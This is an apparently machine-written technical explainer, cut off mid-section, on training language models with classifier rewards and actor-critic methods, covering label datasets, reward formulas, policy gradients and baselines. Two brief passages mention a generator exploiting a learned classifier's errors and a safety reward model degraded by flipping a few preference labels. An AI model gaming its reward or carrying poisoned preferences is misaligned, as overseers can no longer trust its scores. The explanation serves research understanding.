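# Training text generators with classifier rewards and actor-critic methods

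## What it means to train a text generator with a classifier

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next small piece of text. It learns to do this by imitating a large body of human writing, including the bad writing. Training with a classifier reward is one way to correct the model afterwards. People label example texts, for instance as moral or immoral, toxic or harmless, and a second program, the classifier, learns to predict those labels. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and reward, then makes the language model more likely to produce text that the classifier scores highly. Actor-critic training adds a third learned component, the critic, which predicts the score from an unfinished text so that training can estimate how much each word raised or lowered it.

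The idea comes from machine translation and summarisation. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) trained generators directly on automatic metrics such as BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a human reference. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) added a critic. Later work replaced the metric with a model trained to predict human approval. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used a model fitted to people's choices among possible continuations of a passage.

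### How a generator writes, and what it copies

A text generator writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the generator (the language model in training) gives every token in the vocabulary a probability based on the text so far. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, gives the example of a model that continues "The quick brown fox jumps" with "over", then "the", then "lazy", then "dog", each time working from the lengthened text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it.

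Given the prompt "My friend Amy needs a lift to the airport. I should", a text generator might continue with "offer to drive her there" or "stay home and watch television". Both completions are grammatical and are things that people write.

Maximum-likelihood training, the standard way of setting the probabilities, goes through human-written documents and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make each token that came next more probable. The procedure does not take into account whether the text is true or decent. If the documents contain a remark that one should never help one's friends, making that remark more probable improves the model's score on the training objective. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and buggy code as things that models imitate in this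 way.

They also measured how much of the unwanted text comes from the training objective rather than the documents. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic toxicity classifier gave samples from the model that simply imitated its data an average toxicity probability of 0.0141. Another model trained on the same documents with a marker for good or bad before every sentence, and when prompted for good text it averaged 0.0011. The same classifier placed the markers and graded the samples, which partly accounts for the size of the drop. Still, both models trained on the same offensive sentences, and the imitating model reproduced them at a higher rate. Removing the worst documents also reduced unwanted text, but in the experiments on private information and code style it lowered general ability more than any other method they tried.

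Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, better chosen dataset, does not solve the problem if the objective stays the same. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on short stories about moral choices in *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values*, the paper that introduced the actor-critic method SENSEI. In one story, Miles needs help getting to the airport in a wheelchair and phones his friend Amy. The model's loss, which is lower for text it gives a higher probability, was 0.023 for the ending in which Amy agrees to help and 0.019 for the ending in which she stays home to watch TV. The gap is small, and one example picked as an illustration can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can fit the dataset well and still give the wrong ending a higher probability. Another example shows how readily a model trained to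 imitate text follows its prompt. The prompt describes a friend in trouble whom the speaker has decided not to help, then mentions that the speaker's mother needs help too, and ends with "I should". GPT-2 could continue with "not help her", referring to the mother.

Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to an asymmetry in maximum likelihood training, which penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a text that occurs in the data, but only lightly for spreading some probability over text that nobody wrote. This pushes the model to cover everything. Someone reading its output has the opposite concern. They want each text the model produces to be acceptable, and it matters little to them if some acceptable texts never appear. These two concerns correspond to the two directions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution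 lies from another, whose value depends on which distribution comes first.

Maximum-likelihood training also creates a simpler mismatch: the model continues human text during training, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes, which accumulate. Ranzato and colleagues call this exposure bias. Having the model generate its own text during training, and scoring the result, removes the mismatch.

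### Writing as a sequence of rewarded choices

Reinforcement learning works this way, and it describes the process in terms of states, actions and a policy. The state is the situation in which a choice is made, here the prompt plus the text so far. The action is the next token. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. For a language model, the policy is the set of next-token probabilities the generator already produces. In the running example, one state is "My friend Amy needs a lift to the airport. I should offer to", one available action is "drive", and taking it leads to a new state with "drive" added to the end.

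A reward is a number that follows an action, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end. The classifier scores only finished texts, so in the simplest setup the last token receives the classifier's score as its reward and every other token receives zero. The return is then the same at every position, so "offer" and "there" get equal credit for the score, although "offer" plainly contributed more to it. The critic is meant to ease this problem.

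The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) usually treats the whole completion as a single action, rather than dividing it into tokens, because each prompt gets one answer and one score. This is often enough for a system without a critic. A critic makes predictions partway through the text, so it needs the division into tokens.

Lambert also points to a difference from older reinforcement learning, where the reward is a fixed part of the environment, as in a video game or a balancing task. A classifier used as the reward is learned and has errors of its own, and a generator that trains against it for too long can learn to exploit those errors (over-optimisation).

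### Generator, classifier and critic

The name "critic" can be confusing because the classifier is what scores finished texts. The classifier receives a prompt with a complete text and returns a score, roughly an estimate of how likely people would be to label the text acceptable. It learned to do this from human labels. The critic receives an unfinished text and predicts the score the classifier will give once the generator has written the rest. It learns from the classifier's scores for texts the generator has written, not directly from human labels.

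Bahdanau and colleagues define the value of a token as the expected score if the generator outputs that token and then keeps sampling from its own probabilities. The critic's correct forecast of this value therefore depends on how the generator tends to continue a sentence. Suppose one generator usually continues "I should stay" with "home and watch television", and another with "with her until the plane leaves". The classifier gives each finished sentence the same score whichever generator wrote it, but the correct forecast at "stay" is low for the first generator and high for the second. As the generator changes during training, the critic has to keep learning to stay accurate.

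| Part | Takes in | Gives out | Learns from | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator (actor, policy) | Prompt and text so far | Probabilities for the next token | Human text, then rewards | Updated |
| Classifier | Prompt and finished text | A score | Human labels | Frozen |
| Critic (value function) | Prompt and unfinished text | A forecast of the score | Scores of the generator's own texts | Updated |
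| Reference model | Prompt and text so far | Probabilities for comparison | Nothing further | Frozen |

The reference model in the last row is a copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning, and training uses it to limit how far the generator drifts. The table describes the usual arrangement. Liu and colleagues train their classifier before the loop begins and then keep it fixed, because the loop minimises only the losses of the actor and the critic. Other designs collect more human labels during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* includes a variant in which labellers keep rating the generator's output as the generator changes.

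These parts have different functions, but they need not be separate in the software. In SENSEI, the critic is a small extra layer on top of the generator's network, so the two share most of their parameters. PPO, the best-known reinforcement learning algorithm for language models that uses a critic, commonly gives the critic its own large network, according to Lambert. In both cases, the generator writes without the critic after training.

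The classifier sets the training objective for the other two, so the labels it learned from matter a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* compares generators trained to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. One was trained against a classifier of sentiment in reviews, and others against models of what human labellers chose for this task. Labellers preferred the output of the generator trained on human choices in 77% of contexts. Review sentiment was apparently a poor substitute for human judgements of the story continuations themselves.

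### Once round the loop

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the generator completes the Amy prompt in only the two ways given above. The offer to drive her has probability 0.30, and staying home has probability 0.70. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The generator samples several completions, and the classifier scores each one together with the prompt. The completion that makes an offer scores 0.95, and the one about an evening at home scores 0.10. Before the first token of either, an accurate critic would have predicted the generator's average score on this prompt, which is 0.355. The advantage is the actual score minus this prediction, so it is positive for the offer and negative for the evening at home. The update therefore makes "offer" somewhat more probable after "I should" and "stay" somewhat less probable.

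Training also updates the critic, moving its forecasts closer to the actual scores. Because the generator now helps Amy slightly more often, the correct forecast for the prompt alone is higher than before. The classifier and the reference model don't change. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

The reward doesn't specify the right completion, so the generator can earn a high score with a sentence that no labeller has read. This lets it go beyond the labelled examples, for better or worse. But it can only learn from what it writes, so if it never wrote a completion that offered Amy a lift, training could not reinforce one. All these systems therefore start with maximum-likelihood training, despite its faults. Ranzato and colleagues put typical vocabularies at 10,000 words or more and typical sentences at 10 to 30 words, so even the shortest of these sentences has about 10<sup>40</sup>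 possible forms, and a generator that started with random choices would almost never produce a good one. Bahdanau and colleagues also pretrain the critic, using the output of a frozen actor, because a random critic gives the actor no useful signal.

### Why the score cannot flow back through the words

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which starts from a final number and works backwards, calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would change that number. The classifier and the generator are both neural networks, so it may seem simpler to connect them and use backpropagation to adjust the generator directly for a higher score.

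The chain breaks at the random draw between them. If the probability of "offer" rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the draw nearly always yields the same token as before, so the classifier reads the same text and the score does not change. Occasionally the token flips from "stay" to "offer" and the score jumps from 0.10 to 0.95. Because the score is constant except for these jumps, it has no slope to follow. *NeuroMAS* (2026), a paper on training systems of several language models together, justifies using reinforcement learning on the grounds that generated text is discrete, so the reward has no derivative through the sampled tokens.

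The classifier is not the obstacle, because a reward model is differentiable with respect to its input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network), as *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) points out. The paper's method uses this to improve a continuous representation of the whole response, which it converts into tokens only at the end. This would not work with BLEU, which has no usable derivative.

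Another way around this is to skip drawing a token and pass on the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) defends this approach for image generators that build pictures from discrete tokens, put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, and produce the whole image in one step. The approach suits the Amy prompt less well, because a blend of 30% "offer" and 70% "stay" corresponds to no word. The generator would have to write its next token after that blend, and the classifier learned its judgements from real sentences.

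Reinforcement learning still samples text, but it optimizes the average score over many completions instead of the score of a single one. The average changes smoothly with the token probabilities, whereas the score of a single completion jumps. For example, when the probability of the offer goes from 0.30 to 0.31, the average goes from 0.355 to 0.3635. Policy gradient methods estimate the slope of this average from samples by making each sampled token more or less probable according to the score that followed. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, needs only the score itself, so it works equally well with BLEU, a classifier or a human rating.

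The estimate is right on average but noisy, because each token's credit depends on all the random choices that came after it. *Soft-Di[M]O* calls the variance prohibitive for outputs of hundreds or thousands of tokens. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the critic to reduce this variance, since its forecast of the score varies less than the score of one randomly sampled ending. But the forecast can be wrong, especially early in training, when the critic is still learning from a generator that is itself changing.

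## Turning human labels into a reward

The classifier scores in the Amy example, 0.95 for one completion and 0.10 for the other, were assumed. In a real system, people label example texts, a classifier learns from those labels, and a formula turns the classifier's output into the reward. Decisions at each step, starting with which question the annotators answer, affect what the generator learns.

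### What the labels mean

The comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, from the American children's magazine *Highlights*, is a source of moral labels that needs no annotators. It shows two boys in everyday situations, where Gallant behaves properly and Goofus does not. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) extracted 1,387 sentences from strips of 1995 to 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. Gallant's actions count as "normative", meaning in keeping with social norms, and Goofus's as "non-normative", so the labels reflect how the strip's writers wanted American children to behave.

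After fine-tuning on half of the sentences, BERT, a language model suited to classifying text rather than writing it, matched the labels on 90.8% of the other half. Twenty people matched the labels only 81.8% of the time. This gap is weak evidence that BERT judges manners better than people do, because the people answered a slightly different question, whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, and BERT may partly have learned how the writers phrase a Goofus panel.

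Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) concede in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* that a two-way label is a coarse picture of social values. For 400 panels, 150 crowd workers chose the three principles, from a list of 27, that the action most clearly upheld or violated. Their agreement was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people often gave different reasons for a verdict even when it was fixed in advance.

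Crowd workers wrote the 12,000 short stories that Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues published in *Moral Stories* (2020). Each worker chose one of three suggested norms and invented a situation, a goal and two ways of reaching the goal, one that observes the norm and one that breaks it. An action counts as "immoral" if it breaks the story's norm. In one story the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James breaks it by letting his border collie run free on a walk, which few readers would call immoral without the norm.

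RoBERTa, a classifier related to BERT, also depended on the norm. It was right 79% to 84% of the time when given only the action, depending on the test set, and 87% to 92% when also given the norm. Adding the situation, the goal and the consequence raised its accuracy to 99%, largely because the workers had tended to give moral actions happy endings. A reward classifier usually sees a prompt and a completion with no norm attached, so the action-only accuracy is the best guide to how well it would do.

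The ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), includes about 25,000 examples on deontology, the branch of ethics concerned with duties and rules. In some, one person asks another to do something, such as walking the dog, and the other gives an excuse. It is reasonable to reply that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs. Other examples list supposed duties of a role, such as a teacher's duty to give feedback or to cook dinner for the students. Each example is labelled by whether the excuse or duty is reasonable. Workers from the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the examples, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. The best model labelled every example correctly in 64.1% of the groups of related examples on the ordinary test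 and 37.2% on a harder one, compared with 6.3% for guessing.

Most toxicity labels are for comments from online discussions. *Wikipedia Talk Labels* contains over 100,000 comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia articles, and several crowd workers marked each one as toxic or healthy. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used Wikipedia comments for public competitions and added labels for subtypes such as threats, insults and identity attacks, which TensorFlow lists in its copy of the data. A later Jigsaw release kept the individual judgements of almost 9,000 people, with 3 to 10 for a typical comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. A classifier trained on these judgements can learn how likely a person is to find a comment toxic, instead of what the majority decided.

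The labels in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) are a classifier's output. The dataset contains 100,000 sentences from web pages, scored with Jigsaw's Perspective API, an online service that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, cut every sentence in half, and scored both halves. The first half serves as a prompt for a generator. People influenced the labels only indirectly, through the comments from Wikipedia and news sites on which Jigsaw had trained the service.

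| Source | Text | Who decides the label | What the good label means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofus and Gallant | 1,387 sentences from a comic strip | The strip's writers | Gallant does it |
| Moral Stories | 12,000 stories of seven sentences | The worker who wrote the story | The action observes the stated norm |
| ETHICS deontology | About 25,000 excuses and duties | Crowd workers, minus contested items | The excuse or duty is reasonable |
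| Wikipedia Talk Labels | Over 100,000 discussion comments | Several crowd workers per comment | The comment is a healthy contribution |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 100,000 halved web sentences | The Perspective API | The toxicity score is below 0.5 |

The choice of labels affects which behavior the reward encourages. Spending the evening at home in front of the television would be non-normative in a Goofus panel and immoral under a norm of helping one's friends, but a toxicity classifier would not flag it. Toxicity scores alone would therefore not train a generator to write that the character offers Amy a lift instead.

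Perspective is also shutting down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, with no new access requests after February 2026 and no help with migration. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that what it measures had never been stable. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions to annotators require only one of these two conditions.

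*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warns that Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update, and that users could not call an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that rescoring the same RealToxicityPrompts sentences with a later version cut the number of prompts rated toxic by a net 49%. They have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study the service, but nobody will be able to use it to score a new generator's output.

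### From labels to a probability

For each text, the classifier computes a real number z, which the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) converts into the probability p that the text is acceptable. For a toxicity classifier, p is one minus the toxicity score. The number z is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), with natural logarithms throughout.

Let y be the human label, 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. Training minimises the average of the binary cross-entropy loss:

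L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given text. If people accept the offer to drive Amy and the classifier gives it p = 0.95, the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. If the classifier gives it 0.10 instead, the loss is about 2.30. The loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct label approaches zero, so confident mistakes add far more to it than hesitant ones.

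When people disagree about a text, the loss is lowest if p equals the share of them who accept it. If seven of ten annotators accept a completion, training on all ten labels pulls p towards 0.7, whereas training on the majority vote pulls it towards 1, as if all ten had agreed. Two classifiers trained on the same ten people's labels could therefore give quite different rewards.

### Four rewards from one probability

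Reinforcement learning needs one number per text, and there are several common ways to compute it from p. One is the hard label, which is 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The others are p itself, its logarithm and the log-odds.

| Reward | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | Gain from 0.9 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability p | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.090 |
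| log p | −0.693 | −0.105 | −0.010 | 0.095 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 2.197 | 4.595 | 2.398 |

Under the hard label, a good text that already scores 0.9 gains nothing by improving, and neither does a bad text that rises from 0.01 to 0.4. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) use the hard label in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*. They apply no penalty when their classifier labels a sentence normative. When it labels a sentence non-normative, they increase the generator's loss in proportion to its average loss per word.

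For good texts, the probability p and its logarithm give almost the same reward for an improvement, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. But raising p from 0.01 to 0.10 increases the reward by 0.09 if the reward is p and by 2.30 if it is log p, so using the logarithm mainly rewards improving the worst texts.

Log-odds have no upper bound. Moving from a probability of 0.9 to 0.99 adds more to the reward than moving from 0.5 to 0.9, and moving from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another 2.31. Using log-odds as the reward can therefore change which generator ranks higher. Suppose one generator's texts all score 0.9, while another's score 0.99 half of the time and 0.5 the other half. The first has the higher average probability, 0.90 against 0.745, but the second has the higher average log-odds, 2.30 against 2.20, even though the classifier gives half of its texts only even odds.

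### Labels on pairs of texts

Single labels cannot rank two texts that both deserve a 1. "Offer to drive her there" and "offer to drive her there and carry her bags" are both acceptable, but many people would prefer the second. Annotators can express that preference by comparing both completions and choosing one.

The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a hidden score r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between scores. For completions A and B of the same prompt:

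P(people prefer A to B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A is the annotators' choice, the loss is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). This is the cross-entropy loss with y = 1 and the difference in scores in place of z. A reward model that learns from preferences is therefore also a classifier. During training, its input is a pair of texts, and the label indicates which one the annotators chose. Liu, Shi and Sun show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) that if r is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two texts' features. After training, the reward model scores one text at a time, on a scale with no upper limit, like log-odds.

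Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give A an 82% chance of winning, and so do scores of 102.0 and 100.5. The data determine only the differences between scores, and since each comparison stays within one prompt, every prompt could have its own arbitrary constant added to its scores. An accurate critic removes this constant, because its forecast for the prompt includes it and the advantage subtracts the forecast. No later step can recover whether a text was acceptable at all, because one completion wins even when both are bad.

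Comparing pairs of comments also helps when some people are stricter than others. Each person has their own threshold for calling a comment toxic, and a majority vote hides these differences, as Jigsaw explained when it launched *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, a competition on comparing comments. Saying which of two comments is worse is easier, and a strict person and a lenient one can give the same answer. When neither comment is toxic, though, people often pick at random.

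Hendrycks and colleagues used about 23,000 pairs of situations for the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, where a model scores how pleasant a situation is. They reasoned that a coarse numerical scale would not separate situations of similar quality, and that pleasantness has no natural zero or unit. The model's scores ranked many situations sensibly but were sensitive to wording. A half-full cup scored 0.2 and a half-empty one scored −1.7. Winning $100,000 scored slightly higher than winning $101,000.

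An early comparison by the AI company Anthropic suggested that learning from preferences helps mainly when the data is ranked. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters either to tell better answers from worse ones or only to imitate good answers. On graded data, such as summaries ranked by quality, the models trained to tell answers apart were much more accurate, and their advantage often grew with model size. On data with two possible verdicts, including four of the ETHICS tasks and whether computer code passes its tests, the two methods were about equally accurate. But the graded and two-way data covered different tasks, so the result does not show that training on pairs would work better than training on single labels for the same texts. The comparison also measured the accuracy of the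 judging model, not the quality of a generator trained on its scores.

### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Preference pairs are still used for safety training. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) took Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, replaced the output layer with one that produces a single score, and trained them on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. The larger model scored 94.9 out of 100 on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Reversing the labels of a small, well-chosen set of pairs sharply reduced this score but barely changed the score for ordinary chat.

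Language models now do much of the work that small classifiers once did, and Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason for closing Perspective. A guard classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model trained further to mark a message as safe or unsafe according to a written list of hazards. Its probability for "safe" can serve as p. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that does a similar job from instructions alone. A developer can ask it whether a completion is acceptable and get p by dividing its probability for "yes" by the sum of its probabilities for "yes" and "no".

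A rubric splits the question into yes-or-no checks and combines their points into a graded reward. For the Amy prompt, a developer might give three points for offering practical help and one for asking when the flight leaves. A judge checks each item, and "offer to drive her there" earns three points out of four, for a reward of 0.75.

Guards, judges and rubrics take part of a label's meaning from written text instead of annotators' judgement, so a developer can change it without collecting new labels. *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (Bang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presented an early classifier of this kind for sexism. It reads a value together with the content, so it can label a remark about women's roles sexist under one value and not under the opposite one. The best model chose correctly among "sexist", "non-sexist" and "not applicable" in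 74% of cases, compared with 34% for random answers. That is well short of reliable, though the underlying models were tiny by current standards.

Swapping one classifier for another can reverse the reward. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) lists texts on which Llama Guard and Perspective disagree most. On a scale where a high score means harmful, an advertisement for pornography scored 0.97 with Llama Guard and 0.02 with Perspective. A diary entry about a terrible day, full of swearing, scored 0.01 with Llama Guard and 0.93 with Perspective. These are hand-picked extremes, but both classifiers may be working as intended, since Llama Guard's list of hazards includes sexual content, while Perspective measures rudeness.

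### When a score of 0.9 means nine in ten

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so people should accept about nine in ten of the texts to which it gives p = 0.9. A classifier can be fairly accurate but badly overconfident, for example if it gives 0.99 to every text it favours and is right about 90% of them. This overconfidence makes no difference when the reward is the hard label, but it raises a log-odds reward from 2.20 to 4.60.

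Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are probabilities in this sense. Gehman and colleagues treat them as probabilities because Jigsaw adjusted them with isotonic regression, a standard calibration method. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing language models, interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that seven of ten human moderators would call the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, unlike real collections.

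The resulting error can be large. Suppose a score of 0.7 is exactly right on the balanced set, so the odds of toxicity are 7 to 3. If only 5% of the texts in another collection are toxic, and the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in the balanced set, the odds shrink by a factor of 19, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 11%. Reinforcement learning changes this proportion because it trains the generator to produce fewer toxic texts. A classifier that was perfectly calibrated at the start could therefore become miscalibrated during training, even if its parameters stayed the same.

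An intermediate score also doesn't reliably identify a text that people would disagree about. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 moral situations that had divided readers, and tested whether they could use a model's confidence to distinguish these from clear cases. The three models they tested scored between 56% and 69%, where 50% is chance.

### Accuracy on generated text

All these classifiers learn from particular collections of text, mostly written by people, and are then used to score generated text. Generated sentences can drift off topic, contradict themselves or combine phrases in ways that people rarely do. A classifier may have done well on human text by relying on certain words that usually came with the meaning it was supposed to detect, but generated text may use those words without that meaning.

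Gehman and colleagues compared their judgements with Perspective's output on 100 web documents and 100 texts from GPT-2. Agreement was 88% on the web documents and 80% on the generated texts, and the correlation with the toxicity score fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Because the samples are small, chance could explain some of the difference.

Peng and colleagues ran a larger check before using their classifiers as rewards. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-2 on five collections: plot outlines from a writers' manual called *Plotto*, summaries of science fiction, everyday stories, toxic comments and reviews. Each copy then continued sentences from its collection. Seventy crowd workers labelled the continuations, with at least three labels per sentence, and the majority label was treated as correct.

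| Collection | Generated sentences labelled | Agreement with crowd workers on generated text | Accuracy on held-out corpus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotto | 100 | 81.25% | 89.67% |
| Science fiction | 300 | 82.11% | 87.51% |
| Everyday stories | 100 | 90.57% | 94.56% |
| Toxic comments | 400 | 86.84% | 94.27% |
| Reviews (sentiment) | 200 | 88.14% | 93.90% |

Peng and colleagues concluded that any shift between the two kinds of text was "likely inconsequential". The classifiers do remain useful, with agreement between 81% and 91%, but accuracy fell in all five collections. On toxic comments the error rate more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%, and with 400 sentences this is unlikely to be chance. Because the reward here is a hard label, each error penalises an acceptable sentence or fails to penalise a bad one.

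Some of the drop may come from the tests rather than from the generated text. When Frazier and colleagues first labelled the Plotto and science-fiction sentences, they discarded those on which annotators disagreed. If the held-out test used the same labels, it contained fewer ambiguous sentences than the generated text did and would have been easier for any classifier.

The check also came before reinforcement learning, when the copies of GPT-2 had only learned to imitate their collections. Reinforcement learning pushes them towards sentences that the classifier scores highly, which makes the sentences it wrongly accepts more frequent along with the good ones. The classifier's accuracy on the earlier output is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the later output.

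## How the actor and the critic learn

Policy gradient methods turn the classifier's scores into small changes to the generator's parameters, and a critic makes those changes less noisy. Researchers developed most of these methods for video games, simulated robots and machine translation, so much of the evidence for them comes from tasks without human labels.

### The policy gradient and REINFORCE

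Let π(y) be the probability that the generator writes completion y for a given prompt, and R(y) the classifier's score for that completion. The average score J weights the score of every possible completion by its probability:

J = Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) R(y)

The gradient, written ∇, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. The classifier stays frozen, so R(y) doesn't change with the generator's parameters, and only π(y) has a slope:

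∇J = Σ<sub>y</sub> R(y) ∇π(y)

There are far too many possible completions to add up. But the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

where E means the average over completions that the generator writes. A program can estimate this average by sampling a few completions. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so with a<sub>t</sub> for the token at position t and s<sub>t</sub> for the prompt and text before it,

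∇J = E[R(y) Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇log π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)]

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, follows the policy gradient directly. It samples a completion, scores it, and adjusts the parameters to make each token in the completion more probable, in proportion to the score.

In the earlier example, the generator produces the offer of a lift to Amy with probability 0.30 and the evening at home with probability 0.70, and the classifier scores these completions 0.95 and 0.10. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the offer, the slope of log π with respect to that parameter is 0.70 for the offer and −0.30 for the evening at home. A sampled offer gives a gradient estimate of 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, and a sampled evening at home gives 0.10 × (−0.30) = −0.030. The average of these estimates, weighted by the completions' probabilities, is 0.1785, which equals the slope of the average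 score.

Neither estimate is close to 0.1785, though, and seven samples in ten have the wrong sign. The evening at home gets a small positive score, so REINFORCE makes it slightly more probable whenever the generator writes it. Training improves the generator only because the rarer offers produce much larger updates in the other direction.

### Why one score is noisy, and how a baseline helps

A baseline is a number that training subtracts from the score before using it. Subtracting the average score, 0.355, makes the result for the evening at home negative, so both samples now push the parameter in the right direction:

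| Baseline | Estimate from the offer | Estimate from the evening at home | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | −0.030 | 0.1785 | 0.318 |
| 0.355 (average score) | 0.417 | 0.077 | 0.1785 | 0.156 |
| 0.695 | 0.1785 | 0.1785 | 0.1785 | 0 |

Subtracting the average score halves the standard deviation of the estimate without changing its average. A baseline of 0.695 would remove the noise completely, but this is possible only because the example has two completions and one parameter. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that subtracting the expected score generally gives almost the lowest possible variance.

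The baseline adds no bias because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1. If b is the baseline at some point in the text, its average contribution to the gradient is

Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | s) b ∇log π(a | s) = b Σ<sub>a</sub> ∇π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

Raising the probability of one token lowers the total probability of the others by the same amount, so the contributions cancel. The proof requires that b not depend on the token it applies to, but b can depend on the prompt and on everything written before that token.

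This freedom matters for long texts. Suppose the generator writes 99 friendly tokens and ends with an insult. The classifier gives the whole text a low score, and REINFORCE with one baseline for the prompt makes the friendly tokens less probable along with the insult. In other samples the same opening leads to better endings, so the errors eventually cancel, but this can take very many samples. Schulman and colleagues explain that the variance grows with the length of the sequence because each action's effect is mixed up with those of earlier and later actions. A baseline that changes from token to token can account for how well the text was going before each choice.

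### What the critic forecasts

The critic supplies this changing baseline. The value function V(s) is the average score that it should forecast for an unfinished text s, and Q(s, a) is the same average once the generator has added token a. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the token is better than the generator's average choice at that point. Q is unknown during training, but the score of the completion the generator wrote is an unbiased sample of it, so that score minus the critic's forecast estimates the advantage. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) builds its advantage actor-critic method on this idea, using up to a fixed number of actual rewards and then the critic's forecast for the rest. Many copies of a game run in parallel, and each updates shared parameters whenever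 it finishes a short stretch of play. In A2C, the synchronous version, all copies finish their stretch before each update.

They also rewarded the policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. This entropy bonus discourages the policy from settling on one action too early, because doing so can stop learning. In the Amy example, the slope of the average score is p(1 − p) × 0.85, where p is the probability of the offer. The slope is 0.1785 at p = 0.30 but less than 0.001 at p = 0.001. A generator that almost always chooses staying home therefore learns very slowly to choose the offer, even though the offer scores far higher.

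The critic learns by regression. For each unfinished text, training moves the critic's forecast towards a target by reducing the squared difference between them. The target can be the final score or the critic's forecast one token later. Final scores are noisy, while later forecasts contain the critic's errors.

Schulman and colleagues update the policy before the critic because a critic that has just been fitted to the latest samples would already predict their results. In the extreme case, it would predict them perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from those samples.

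### Credit for three tokens

The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how much one token changed the critic's forecast:

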